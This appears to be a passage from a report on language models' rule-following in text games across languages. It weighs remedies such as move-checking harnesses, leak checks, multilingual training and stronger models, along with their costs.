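A program can block illegal moves in games with a fixed set of moves. *AutoHarness* (2026) automatically writes such programs for game-playing models and tests them on 145 English-language TextArena games. It leaves out the nine games in which players write free text, including Mafia and Codenames. Those games are the most like Spyfall, and they have no list of legal moves.

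**Leak checks.** The engine can search each reply for the secret before passing it on, and request another reply if it finds a match. How well this works depends on the language. If a model leaks equally often in English and Finnish, a check that catches 95% of leaks in English but only 60% in Finnish would let through eight times as many in Finnish.

False alarms also add up. A check that blocks 2% of harmless statements will interrupt about 15% of Spyfall games during the eight statements before the spy's first guess. A check for the name also does not catch hints.

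**Training in more languages.** Training on correct replies in several languages should help with formats. Cheng and colleagues cite 2021 work by Turc and colleagues in which the training language affected how well a skill carried over to other languages, and English was not always the best choice. Models can also be trained to repair invalid replies. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) shows small models an invalid reply from a dialogue game and trains them to produce the correct one. This method could be used with Irish or Maltese games if someone checks the correct replies.

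Broad language coverage alone isn't enough. Apertus has multilingual training data but completed fewer than half of its clembench games.

**Using a stronger model** is the remedy with the most direct multilingual evidence, from GPT-5.4 in clembench and the two Gemini models in Spyfall. It is also the most expensive. A full clembench run with GPT-5.4 cost about $33 per language on average, compared with $0.60 for Gemma-4-26B. The GPT-5.4 run cost $25 in English and $54 in Irish.

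General benchmark scores are not a reliable way to choose a model that will follow rules across languages. Of the three small models in the self-play experiment, Gemma had the lowest average on Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, with 49.9% compared with about 62% for the other two, but it had the smallest language gap and the fewest invalid poker moves. A developer choosing a model for Hebrew users would learn more from running a few hundred games in Hebrew.
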